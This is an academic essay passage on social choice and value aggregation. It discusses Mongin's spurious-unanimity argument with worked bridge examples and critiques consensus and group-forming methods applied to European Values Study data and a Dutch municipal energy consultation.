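A river separates a poor country, L, from its fast-growing neighbour, T. L has centuries-old crafts, simple farming that does little harm to the environment, and a peaceful society. An international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it. Everyone in L wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring in enough goods, people and techniques from T to replace a way of life they consider backward. The others think L is too small to interest T's businesses, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience to a way of life they treasure.

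Mongin holds that the organisation should not treat this unanimity as a case for the bridge. His argument uses three claims about an observer, such as the organisation, who ranks options on a society's behalf:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. People's preferences are not, by themselves, such a reason.
3. The observer may use only people's preferences and their own reasons for them.

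Under the second claim, the observer can't rely on the preferences alone. The third leaves only people's reasons for those preferences, and in L these reasons conflict. One group wants the bridge because it will end the old way of life, and the other because it won't. The observer would need a further principle to settle this conflict, which the third claim rules out. So the observer has no reason to rank the bridge above or below the status quo.

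Most people will want to resist the second claim. Mongin defends it by considering tastes. Preferring reading to gymnastics doesn't give someone a good reason to skip exercise or a claim to more public money for libraries, and it still wouldn't if everyone shared that preference. Still, it can seem that what everyone in L wants for L must count for something.

Part of the temptation may come from two other principles, which Mongin separates from Pareto's. One is that citizens' decisions are legitimate because the citizens made them. The other is that an option is better if it increases everyone's welfare. Neither principle is about preferences as such, since people sometimes vote tactically, and a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them. A referendum in L could therefore make the bridge legitimate without showing that it was a good idea.

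### Opposite forecasts

The example is easy to put into numbers, invented here. Let 0 be the value of leaving things as they are. The modernisers give +1 to a bridge that sweeps away the old way of life and −1 to one that leaves it intact, since a little extra comfort would help it to last. They put the chance that it disappears at 90%. The traditionalists have the opposite wishes and put the chance at 10%. The expected value of the bridge is then

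- Modernisers: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- Traditionalists: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

The groups disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, but these disagreements cancel out, so both groups want the bridge. If either group adopted the other's forecast and kept its own wishes, its figure would fall to −0.8. One group will therefore regret the bridge whatever happens to the old way of life.

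Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Even a small difference in probability is enough. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 55%. Now add a spinner that has an 87% chance of landing on red, whether or not the event happens. The first person gives the event and red together a chance of about 52%, and the second about 48%, so only the first thinks the combination more likely than not. A bet on it can therefore lead each person to expect the outcome they prefer.

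*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Voters are split over a proposed amendment, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of the electorate shares its view. Both sides support a proposal to decide the matter by a two-thirds rule because each expects to win.

### The same bridge in two value systems

Value systems can produce the same pattern, with weights in place of probabilities and scores in place of the values of outcomes. Vera and Emil, two invented citizens of L, agree about everything the bridge will do. It will raise the average income but widen the gap between rich and poor. It will end the old farming methods but stop young people from emigrating.

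Vera uses "prosperity" to mean a high average income and "tradition" to mean working as one's grandparents did, so she scores the bridge at +1 for prosperity and −1 for tradition. Emil uses "prosperity" to mean that nobody falls far behind and "tradition" to mean families staying together in their villages, so he scores it at −1 for prosperity and +1 for tradition. Vera cares mostly about prosperity and Emil mostly about tradition.

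| | Weight of prosperity | Weight of tradition | Score under prosperity | Score under tradition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Emil | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Separate averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row averages the weights and the scores separately, much as the distance-minimising method did for the two citizens who disagreed about guns. Vera and Emil both rate the bridge at 0.8, but the group's value system gives it a neutral rating of 0. If both of them lowered their +1 slightly, to +0.8, each would still rate the bridge at 0.62, but its average score would be −0.1 under both values, making the group's overall rating −0.1.

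The reason is that an average of products is not the product of the averages. For any one value,

average of (weight × score) = (average weight × average score) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the people who give the value more weight also tend to score the action higher under it. Here it is 0.4 for each value, which adds up to the missing 0.8. In the gun example, both citizens gave security the same weight, so the covariance was zero and separate averaging gave the average of their verdicts. Separate averaging goes wrong when people support an action because it promotes the values they care about most, as they understand those values, which is probably a common reason for supporting something.

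The same thing can happen in court. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) imagines three judges who must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused harm through that negligence. Each judge rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three would deny damages. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the panel awards damages that no judge supports.

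Requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each condition would solve the problem in this case. But Nehring proves that many decisions have no such fix. For example, if a proposal must satisfy at least two of four criteria, any rule that settles each criterion separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict on the proposal, unless the rule makes one person a dictator.

Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, doesn't think this counts against considering people's criteria. He argues that people have whole perspectives, not just preferences, and that anyone who takes their criteria directly into account will naturally violate the Pareto principle. On this view, a group value system that is indifferent to the bridge isn't wrong merely because Vera and Emil both want it.

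### Working backwards from decisions

Abia and colleagues propose a way to keep a group's choices close to those of its members. Every value system implies preferences over actions, so they measure the distance between two value systems by how far these preferences differ. The consensus is the value system with the smallest total distance from everybody's. They call this principle minimal decision divergence, and recommend it for participatory budgets in which citizens have different ideologies and a poor consensus might discourage them from taking part. It works best with a short list of actions, because with a long one the city would have to use a sample and accept an approximate answer.

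For Vera and Emil, the ideal consensus would rate the bridge at 0.8, as they both do. Vera's value system meets this condition, as do Emil's and a third that weights the two values equally and scores the bridge at +0.8 under both. Neither Vera nor Emil believes that the bridge serves both prosperity and tradition, as the third system implies. But all three systems are at a distance of zero from both citizens, so the principle ranks them equally.

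Adding more actions would not help if the consensus scores are free to vary. If a modeller sets each action's score under every value to the average overall rating that people give that action, the consensus will reproduce those averages whatever the weights are. It could match the group's view of a thousand actions while putting all its weight on a value that nobody cares about. To learn anything about priorities this way, the modeller would have to fix the scores first, which means deciding whose interpretation of the values to use.

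Abia and colleagues also want to preserve the reasoning behind decisions, and have in mind systems that must justify their recommendations openly. Mongin's argument counts against their remedy here, because minimal decision divergence would preserve the shared rating of 0.8 whether Vera and Emil had the same reasons for it or opposite ones. The city would be taking Vera's side if it justified the bridge by its contribution to prosperity, and Emil's if it appealed to tradition, and their shared support for the bridge doesn't help the city choose between these justifications.

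Separate averaging comes closer to Mongin's conclusion because it doesn't recommend the bridge. But a score of 0 means that the bridge is neither good nor bad, while his observer has reached no verdict. The −0.1 in the altered example is even further from his view because it is a verdict against the bridge, which conflicting reasons don't support either.

The choice of reasons will matter once L makes another decision. Suppose the bridge opens and the government then considers taxing the new traders to help people whose incomes have fallen behind. Emil would score the tax highly under prosperity. Vera might score it below zero if she expects it to lower the average income. A consensus value system copied from Emil would probably favour the tax and one copied from Vera would probably oppose it, although both fitted the bridge decision perfectly.

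### Does anybody have to be mistaken?

In Mongin's original story, the two forecasts can't both be true, so at least some people in L would withdraw their support if they knew what was going to happen. That is a good reason to distrust their agreement. Vera's and Emil's forecasts don't conflict, and both will still be glad of the bridge after it opens and everything happens as they predicted. If "prosperity" has no single correct meaning, neither needs correcting, and it is less clear why we should disregard their agreement.

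Some philosophers would reply that one interpretation of a value can be better than another, so Emil may be wrong about what prosperity means, just as a forecaster can be wrong about trade. Scores can also reflect factual beliefs, as they may in the dispute about guns. If Vera and Emil had disagreed about whether the bridge would raise incomes, Mongin's original argument would apply to them directly.

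Mongin offers a second version of the story, without uncertainty. Everyone knows that the bridge will end L's old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group he calls the cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because poor people who are better off will demand a larger role in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the comfort and regret the loss of the old ways. For each group, the effect it welcomes outweighs the other, so both want the bridge. Mongin again denies that their agreement settles the matter, because an observer would first have to decide which effects were good, and the Pareto principle doesn't determine that.

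This version is much less persuasive. When a baker sells a loaf, the baker prefers the money and the customer prefers the bread. These opposite preferences make the sale possible, and nobody thinks it suspect because of them. The second bridge is similar in that everyone gets something they want and knowingly accepts what they give up for it. Our unease about the bridge may come mostly from the cynics' wish to keep the poor out of politics, which would be just as objectionable if everybody in L shared it.

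So the argument seems strongest against an observer who has to explain a decision. If an organisation only wants to know whether anyone will object to the bridge, it is enough to know that everyone wants it, but that is not enough to explain what the bridge is good for.

### Partners and trustees

Nehring thinks the force of the Pareto principle depends on what a group is deciding and for whom. In one of his examples, two partners consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The first partner gives the events chances of 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 10% and 90%. Each calculates a 9% chance that both will occur, just under the 10% needed to break even, and wants to turn the investment down. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for each and 25% for both, which makes the investment look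 excellent.

Nehring finds the case for turning the investment down compelling, because the partners share the profits and losses and both expect to lose money. Investing anyway would be paternalistic, since it would replace their beliefs with supposedly better ones. A liberal would say that people have a right to make mistakes with their own money, even if rational people who know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing and at least one partner must therefore be irrational.

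Now suppose the two are trustees investing for a child. Their own wishes no longer count, and their estimates matter only as information. Nehring argues that the group might then be right to invest, even though each trustee would separately decide against it. He admits this is close to a paradox, because either of them would be right to refuse as sole trustee.

The people of L are more like the partners, since they will live with the bridge. But Nehring assumes that all discussion is over and that everyone knows what everyone else thinks. The modernisers and traditionalists may never have compared their forecasts. If they compared them, kept their opinions and still wanted the bridge, refusing it would be hard to justify.

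A city that builds a value system to represent residents who didn't vote is harder to classify. The residents have their own interests at stake, but the officials act for them somewhat like trustees. Nehring leaves such mixed cases for further work.

Even if the officials are trustees, his argument doesn't justify averaging Vera's and Emil's weights and scores separately. It applies most clearly when the grounds for a decision are independent of one another, and in his examples everyone judges the same grounds. The trustees estimate the chances of the same two events, and the judges share a legal definition of negligence. But Vera and Emil mean different things by prosperity, so the average of their weights, 0.5, isn't a weight on either thing. It may not matter which trustee gave which pair of estimates, but if we separate Vera's and Emil's weights from their scores, we lose track of what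 each weight was for.

### Reasons that differ and reasons that conflict

Very little agreement would be left if it counted only when people had the same reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of people who support protecting endangered species. Some believe they have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant or animal will provide a medicine. Similarly, judges often agree on who wins a case, and on a modest rule that explains why, without agreeing on any deeper theory of equality or liberty. Sunstein calls these incompletely theorized agreements.

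In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) thinks these agreements have real advantages in law. Judges have to decide many cases quickly, and leaving one another's deepest commitments alone shows respect and lets them keep working together. He observes that when judges disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more particular.

Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. People who favour racial equality, for example, may disagree about affirmative action. He notes that such agreements helped Eastern European countries adopt constitutions, whose abstract provisions people then disputed. Two people who both put security first but disagree about guns have this kind of agreement.

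Read literally, Mongin's definition makes the agreement about endangered species spurious, because people's reasons differ. But his argument depends on reasons that conflict. Someone who wants to save a frog for its own sake can also accept that it may yield a medicine, and then has two reasons to save it. An observer can accept both reasons too. In L, by contrast, a moderniser who became convinced that the bridge would leave the old way of life intact would stop supporting it.

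Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that getting people to agree on the facts first does not always prevent spurious agreement when people are unsure of the probabilities. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each of them. If events turn out one way, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and if they turn out the other way, the numbers are reversed. Both politicians put the chance of the first outcome between 20% and 80%. Each will call one policy at least as good as the other only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range.

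At 80%, Ann can expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't either, because he can expect 10 if the chance is 20%. A principle that respected their shared refusal would prevent society from calling the status quo at least as good as the reform. Yet whatever happens, the reform gives one of them 30 and takes 70 from the other, an average loss of 20. Ann and Bob hold the same range of beliefs, and they agree only because they rely on opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes differ, a principle like this one forces society to ignore some people's tastes completely, unless everyone settles on the same exact probabilities.

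They avoid this result by respecting unanimity only when people agree about which outcomes are better. They also consider a less restrictive condition, adapted from work by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, under which an agreement counts if it would survive each person trying out everyone else's probabilities while keeping their own tastes. The agreement in L fails this test because swapping probabilities lowers the bridge's value from 0.8 to −0.8 for both groups.

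A city could adapt the test to value systems by combining each person's weights with the other's scores. Using Emil's scores, Vera would rate the bridge at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and Emil would also rate it at −0.8 using Vera's scores. Suppose they are also considering street lighting, which Vera scores at +0.6 for prosperity and +0.2 for tradition, and Emil at +0.3 and +0.5. All four combinations of weights and scores then give positive ratings, from 0.24 to 0.56, so Vera and Emil would still agree on the lighting if they exchanged scores.

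Failing the test matters less for values than for beliefs. The modernisers should consider the traditionalists' forecast because it might be true, but Vera may see no reason to try out Emil's idea of prosperity. The city could therefore build the bridge and the street lights, since both citizens want them. But when it reports what its citizens value, it should record that they support the bridge for conflicting reasons.

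## European countries and a Dutch municipality: one combined value system or several

Researchers have tried value aggregation on two real datasets, a survey of 34 countries and an energy consultation in a Dutch municipality. No participants were asked to score actions under a value or to weigh one value against another, so the researchers had to infer each person's value system from other answers before combining the systems.

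### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their distance-minimising method on the European Values Study. They treated each country as if it were one person with two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and took all the numbers from three questions:

- How important is religion in your life?
- Do you agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples?
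- Can divorce always be justified, never be justified, or something in between?

The first question supplied the preferences. In Germany, 36% of respondents considered religion important, so the country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is 0.36 and the reverse preference is 0.64. The other two questions supplied the interpretations. Lera-Leri and colleagues put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and separated religious from non-religious respondents. The religious respondents' answers became the country's scores under religiosity, and the others' became its scores under permissiveness.

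| Country | Preference for religiosity | Same-sex parents: religious / non-religious | Divorce: religious / non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 / −0.60 | −0.50 / −0.32 |
| Poland | 0.80 | −0.49 / −0.20 | −0.17 / 0.34 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.60 | −0.83 / −0.85 | −0.32 / −0.13 |
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.75 |
| Czechia | 0.22 | −0.09 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.32 |

Georgia and Czechia have the highest and lowest preference for religiosity of all 34 countries. The consensus depends on the parameter *p*, which controls how much large disagreements count, and on whether every country has equal influence or influence in proportion to its population. Lera-Leri and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 with more values of *p*:

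| Consensus preference for religiosity | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Influence by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

Europe prefers religiosity to permissiveness if every country counts equally. If every person counts equally, it prefers permissiveness at *p* = 1 and *p* = 2, because Germany, France and Great Britain are large and not very religious. From *p* = 3, it prefers religiosity again.

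The figure of 0.504 does not establish a preference in either direction. At *p* = 1 the consensus is a median, and with 34 countries, any number between the two middle values, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, fits the data equally well. The software happened to return a number above 0.5, but it could have returned 0.49, which would have meant a slight preference for permissiveness.

At *p* = ∞ the consensus is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, (0.22 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.58, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. The scores for actions are even less certain. For divorce under permissiveness, Lera-Leri and colleagues give a consensus at *p* = ∞ of 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024, and both are correct solutions. The formula minimises only the largest distance in the table, which is between Azerbaijan and Iceland on same-sex parents, so the score for divorce can vary quite a lot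 without affecting the result.

The preferences also don't show how strongly anyone prefers religiosity to permissiveness. Germany's 0.36 is the share of Germans who find religion important, and respondents weren't asked how important permissiveness was. A German who is both devout and very tolerant therefore counts entirely towards religiosity.

### Attitudes of religious people

In this model, a positive score means that an action promotes a value, so Denmark's 0.53 means that getting divorced promotes religiosity as Danes understand it. It seems much more likely that religious Danes think divorce can be justified, whether because of their faith, in spite of it, or for unrelated reasons.

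In 18 of the 34 countries, same-sex parents have a negative score under permissiveness, and in Azerbaijan the score is slightly lower than under religiosity. These scores are hard to reconcile with any interpretation of permissiveness. The obvious explanation is that many people in these countries are neither religious nor permissive, and that the label "permissiveness" is wrong for them.

Respondents' scores also depend more on their country than on whether they are religious. On same-sex parents, religious respondents score −0.83 in Azerbaijan and 0.54 in Iceland, a gap of 1.37. The largest gap between religious and non-religious respondents in any one country is 0.39, in Croatia. The scores therefore mostly measure a country's general attitude, which its religious and non-religious citizens largely share.

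The difference between religious and non-religious respondents in the same country might be a better estimate of what religiosity means to people. On divorce, religious respondents score 0.22 lower than non-religious ones in Denmark and 0.18 lower in Georgia. These differences are similar, although the original scores, 0.53 for Denmark and −0.50 for Georgia, give the two countries opposite interpretations of religiosity. Religious respondents are less accepting of divorce than non-religious ones in all 34 countries, by 0.03 in Armenia and 0.51 in Poland. The measure is rough, because religious people may also differ from non-religious people in age or education. But it suggests that these countries disagree less about what religiosity requires than the consensus calculation assumes.

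In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues called the action "adoption by homosexual couples", although the survey asked whether such couples are as good parents as others. That is partly a question of fact, and someone could think they are slightly worse parents on average and still support their right to adopt. The researchers also used only one question for each value or action, so nobody can test for measurement invariance.

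Lera-Leri and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate the method and weren't aiming for realistic insights about European values, which is fair. But *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* later used the same scores to group countries, so any mistake in the scores also affects the groups. To find out what religiosity means to religious Danes, researchers would have to ask them in a survey whether their religion permits divorce.

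### An energy consultation in Friesland

The Dutch data come closer to what the theory requires, because people gave reasons for their choices. In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in the province of Friesland, asked residents what mattered to them in future energy policy decisions. It wanted to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met. TU Delft's *Paper published in Sustainability on the first Participatory Value Evaluation* (2022) describes a three-step process in the region that began with a mini-public, a small group of citizens who deliberate together.

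In the online consultation, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, which 45 citizens had helped to develop. Participants could also write a reason for each option they gave points to, and 876 wrote at least one. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) used the points and reasons to estimate each person's ranking of values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version of that paper.

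Four annotators read the reasons and found 18 values in them. The researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. As a first guess, they counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mentioned it:

| Option | Average points | Values relevant at the start |
|---|---|---|
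| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape |
| 5. Focus on storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation |

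The simplest way to estimate a person's ranking of values uses only the points they gave to the options. A value's score is the total points given to the options it is relevant to. Someone who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points scores 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

This works badly. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it always scores 100 and comes first or joint first for everybody. All five values are relevant to options 1 and 2, so points given to those options raise every value's score equally and can't be used to rank a person's values. On average, people gave these two options more than half of their points.

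### Using people's reasons

Siebert and colleagues therefore gave priority to the reasons. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you deliberate. If a value influenced someone's choice, it should appear in the reason they gave.

In an invented example, a resident called Femke gives 60 points to option 1 because the municipality should show leadership, and 40 points to option 2 because people should decide for themselves. Based on her points alone, all five values score 100. The best-performing method then makes three corrections.

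1. It looks for conflicts between her reasons. Her reason for option 1 suggests that she puts leadership above self-determination, and her reason for option 2 suggests the reverse. The method assumes that each value matters only to the option she mentioned it for, so leadership drops to 60 and self-determination to 40.
2. It looks for conflicts between her reasons and her current ranking. Cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation still score 100, but she didn't mention them. The method marks them as irrelevant to options 1 and 2, and they fall to 0.
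3. It uses her reasons to break ties. The last three values remain tied, because she mentioned none of them.

Femke's final ranking is leadership, then self-determination, then the other three. This is plausible, though the second correction treats her not mentioning a value as evidence that she cares less about it. She might care a great deal about the landscape and not mention it because she thinks neither option threatens it.

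To test the method, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators who knew the consultation to read participants' choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. Both evaluators judged the same pair in 269 cases but agreed in only 122 (45%). In those 122 cases, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as points alone. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination.

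Agreement was low partly because the researchers used only pairs that their methods ranked differently. Even so, two informed readers often couldn't agree on what the same few sentences showed about someone's priorities. The rankings also depend heavily on whether researchers use the points or the reasons. Leadership comes last on average with the points and first with the reasons.

The participants could have settled many of these cases. Liscio and colleagues propose software that detects values in people's reasons and then checks with the writers whether the values it detected are correct, starting with those whose points and reasons conflict most. In a simulation with the existing annotations, this order worked no better than a random one, and nobody has yet gone back to the residents to check.

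Another limitation is that some values were mentioned mostly in support of one option. Of 458 mentions of leadership, 349 supported option 1, where the municipality takes the lead. Of 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 supported option 2, where residents do it themselves. Ranking leadership above self-determination therefore means little more than preferring option 1 to option 2. People are unlikely to disagree about which option such values favour, but for the same reason the values add little to the points people had already given the options.

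### One value system for the municipality

In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 of the participants. At *p* = 2, which gives the average, cost-effectiveness came first, nature and landscape came second, and the other three values tied for third. At *p* = 1 the first two tied, and at *p* = ∞ all five tied.

They also combined people's value-option matrices, tables of ones and zeros that record which values each person considers relevant to which options. The results at both extremes are useless. At *p* = 1, every entry in the consensus is 0, because no more than half of the people considered any given value relevant to any given option. The municipality would conclude that cost-effectiveness and nature, the values its residents care about most, are irrelevant to its energy policy. At *p* = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because for each value and option at least one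 person had a 1 and at least one had a 0.

The average is more informative. Leadership was relevant to option 1 for 45% of people, self-determination to option 2 for 40%, and nature and landscape to option 4 for 35%. No other pairing of a value with an option exceeded 18%.

The zeros at *p* = 1 may come from how the researchers filled in the tables. The entries of the average table add up to 2.8, so people had a 1 in about three of the 30 cells on average. But Liscio and colleagues report that their best method leaves an average of 15.7 ones per person. That is more than half the cells, so at least one cell would have a 1 for a majority of people, and the consensus at *p* = 1 couldn't be all zeros. The average table seems to contain mainly the values people mentioned, while the best method's tables also keep the researchers' first guesses for options people didn't write about. Whether the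 municipality's residents have any common view of their values therefore depends on how the researchers treat those options.

### How the groups form

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* replaces the single consensus with several. Each person *i* starts with a table of scores *X*ᵢ, a weight *ω*ᵢ for each value, and two limits, one for scores and one for weights. The method then works as follows:

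1. Two people form a link if their scores and their weights are both close enough. The stricter person's limit decides.
2. Everyone adjusts their scores and weights a little towards those of the people they have links with, and a little back towards their own original position.
3. Everyone checks their links again. They drop people who are now too far away and add people who have come close enough.
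4. The process repeats until everyone in a connected group has the same scores and weights. These are the group's value system.

For the scores, the adjustment in each round is

*X*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *X*ᵢ(*t*) + *ε* Σⱼ ( *X*ⱼ(*t*) − *X*ᵢ(*t*) ) + *α*(*t*) ∇*u*ᵢ

where *j* runs over the people *i* has links with and *ε* is a small number. The last term is the pull back towards *i*'s original scores, and *α*(*t*) shrinks over time so that the group can settle. The function *u*ᵢ measures how satisfied person *i* is with a proposed table of scores *x*:

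*u*ᵢ = −Σ ( (*x* − *x*ᵢ) / (1 − *ω*ᵢ) )²

The sum covers every action and value. Dividing by 1 − *ω*ᵢ makes a change count for more when it affects people who give the value a high weight, so the group's final score is a weighted average in which each member counts in proportion to 1/(1 − *ω*ᵢ)².

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* illustrates this with four friends choosing how to travel. On a scale from 1 to 7, they score a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety, and they weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average of their scores is 3.5. If they form one group, their joint score is about 3.1, because the second friend cares most about safety and counts four times as much as the first.

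This partly answers the objection that earlier methods combined interpretations without considering how much people cared about each value. For Vera and Emil, who both rated the bridge at 0.8, separate averaging gave 0. If their limits let them form a group, the new method gives the bridge a score of about 0.98 under both prosperity and tradition, and so about 0.98 overall. The consensus now supports the bridge more strongly than they do, but again on the assumption that the bridge serves both values.

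The limits are meant to cap the distance between a group's value system and each member's own, but the rules for links only compare people's current positions with one another. Suppose five people score an action at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and each has a limit of 0.5. Everyone can link with their nearest neighbours, and all five scores can gradually move to 0. The people at the ends have then moved by 0.8, which is beyond their limit.

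No one asked the Dutch participants how far they were willing to move, either. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of participants and tried four limits: the first, second and third quartiles of these distances, and the maximum. In each run, all participants had the same limits.

### Eight groups of residents

As the limits widened, the number of groups fell from 45 to 8, then 3 and finally 1. One of the 45 groups was large and the rest were very small, so they don't represent 45 major views. The researchers preferred eight groups, which satisfied people nearly as well as 45. The value-option tables of members of the same group differed by 0.84 on average, compared with 2.47 when everyone was in a single group. Because the tables contain only ones and zeros, this means that roughly one cell differed, compared with six.

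The researchers then ranked the six options for each group with TOPSIS, a standard decision-making method. It gives a higher rank to options that are close to an ideal option with the best score on every value. Option 6, becoming a major energy supplier, came first in one group and last in another.

Such a difference could be useful to a municipality, but the rankings are doubtful. Two groups put option 6 first and two others put option 3 first, although these two options received the fewest points. The groups may be small, but the tables may also be unsuitable for ranking options, as Femke's case shows.

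She gave all her points to options 1 and 2. The corrections left option 1 with only leadership and option 2 with only self-determination, the values she had mentioned for them. The other options didn't change, because she had given no reasons for them that could conflict. Option 3 still has leadership, as well as cost-effectiveness and cooperation, so it beats option 1 whatever weights she gives the values. Option 5 beats option 2 in the same way. If the researchers used these tables, they would conclude that she prefers options to which she gave no points.

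Siebert and colleagues designed the tables to estimate how people rank values, and a 1 means only that a value is relevant to an option. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* treats the same 1 as a good score. Two residents who both care about the landscape might disagree about option 4, large-scale generation in a few places. One supports it because it spares the rest of the countryside. The other rejects it because it would ruin those places, so she gives it no points and no reason. Both would have a 1 for nature and landscape under that option. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators recorded values only where they supported a choice, and suggest using scores that run from negative to positive. Without such scores, opposite interpretations like those in the dispute about guns can't appear in the Dutch data.

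The municipality could check each group's ranking against the points its members gave. If a group's members gave most of their points to option 1 but the method ranks option 3 first for them, the value system it assigned to them is wrong.

### Two groups of countries

With the tightest limits, the method produced 11 groups of European countries. It produced two groups when the limit was the median distance and one when it was the third quartile. When there are two groups, one consists mainly of Eastern European countries, together with Italy and Portugal, and gives more weight to religiosity. The other consists mainly of Western European countries and gives more weight to permissiveness.

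The two groups' scores are as follows:

| | Same-sex parents: religiosity / permissiveness | Divorce: religiosity / permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | −0.62 / −0.38 | −0.37 / 0.15 |
| Second set of scores | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.54 |

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* attributes the first set to the permissive group and the second to the religious one, and says that the religious group views both actions more favourably. The paper must have swapped the two groups, because in the 2022 figures the countries that prefer religiosity are generally the ones with negative scores for same-sex parents.

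The method's own formula confirms that the religious group is the less accepting one, as one would expect. In 17 of the 34 countries, a majority considers religion important. Weighting each of these 17 by 1/(1 − *ω*)² gives scores under religiosity of −0.61 for same-sex parents and −0.36 for divorce, almost exactly those in the first set.

The countries also have very unequal influence in this calculation. Georgia's weight for religiosity is 0.94, so it counts in proportion to 1/0.06², or about 278. Portugal's is 0.67, so it counts for about 9. Georgia alone supplies nearly half of the total for these 17 countries. It may be reasonable to give a country more influence over the meaning of a value it cares about, but it is hard to see why Georgia should count about 30 times as much as Portugal.

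Portugal fits poorly in this group. Its religious respondents score same-sex parents at 0.11, compared with the group's −0.62. Over all four scores, Portugal is 1.02 away from its own group and 0.31 away from the Western one. It probably ended up with the Eastern countries because two countries need similar weights as well as similar scores to form a link, and religion is important to many Portuguese. The limit in this run was the median distance between countries, which is less than 1.02, so Portugal moved further than its limit should have allowed. This can happen at the end of a chain of links.

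Portugal resembles Poland in how much religion matters to its people, but it resembles Spain in what they think of divorce and same-sex parents. A single grouping of people by their value systems can't show both similarities.

### Better fit and the same decision

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* reports that people are substantially more satisfied with several agreements than with one. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because splitting a group and taking new averages can never increase the total squared distance between people's scores and their group's average. Suppose four people score an action at 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. Their average is 0, and their squared distances from it add up to 2. If the first two and the last two form separate groups, with averages of 0.7 and −0.7, the total falls to 0.04. Even pairing 0.8 with −0.8 and 0.6 with −0.6 leaves the total at 2. With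 one person per group, the total is always zero.

The comparison also favours the new method because it measures satisfaction with the function *u*, which the new method maximises, while the older method, at *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞, minimises a different distance. A fairer test would compare the new method with another way of dividing the same people into eight groups. An even better test would be to hide each participant's points for one option and see whether their group's value system could predict them.

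The groups can still be useful. In the example with four people, the average of 0 describes nobody, and it is more accurate to report that half are strongly in favour and half strongly against. If the Dutch tables recorded whether an option helped or harmed each value, the municipality could use the groups to see where its residents disagree and which values they appeal to.

As with gun rules, the choice between one combined value system and several depends largely on whether the groups can decide separately. European countries have their own divorce laws, so they don't need a common score for divorce. Súdwest-Fryslân, however, has one energy policy. The municipality can combine some options, such as investing in storage while residents generate their own power, but it can't both take the lead and leave everything to the market.

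Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to find a consensus within each community first and then combine the communities. Combining them raises the original problem again, because the few groups mean different things by their values. If every group counts equally, a participant who forms a group alone has as much influence as the large main group. If each group counts in proportion to its size and the method takes plain averages, the result is the same consensus the municipality would have had without groups.

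## Learning one common meaning for each value from people's choices

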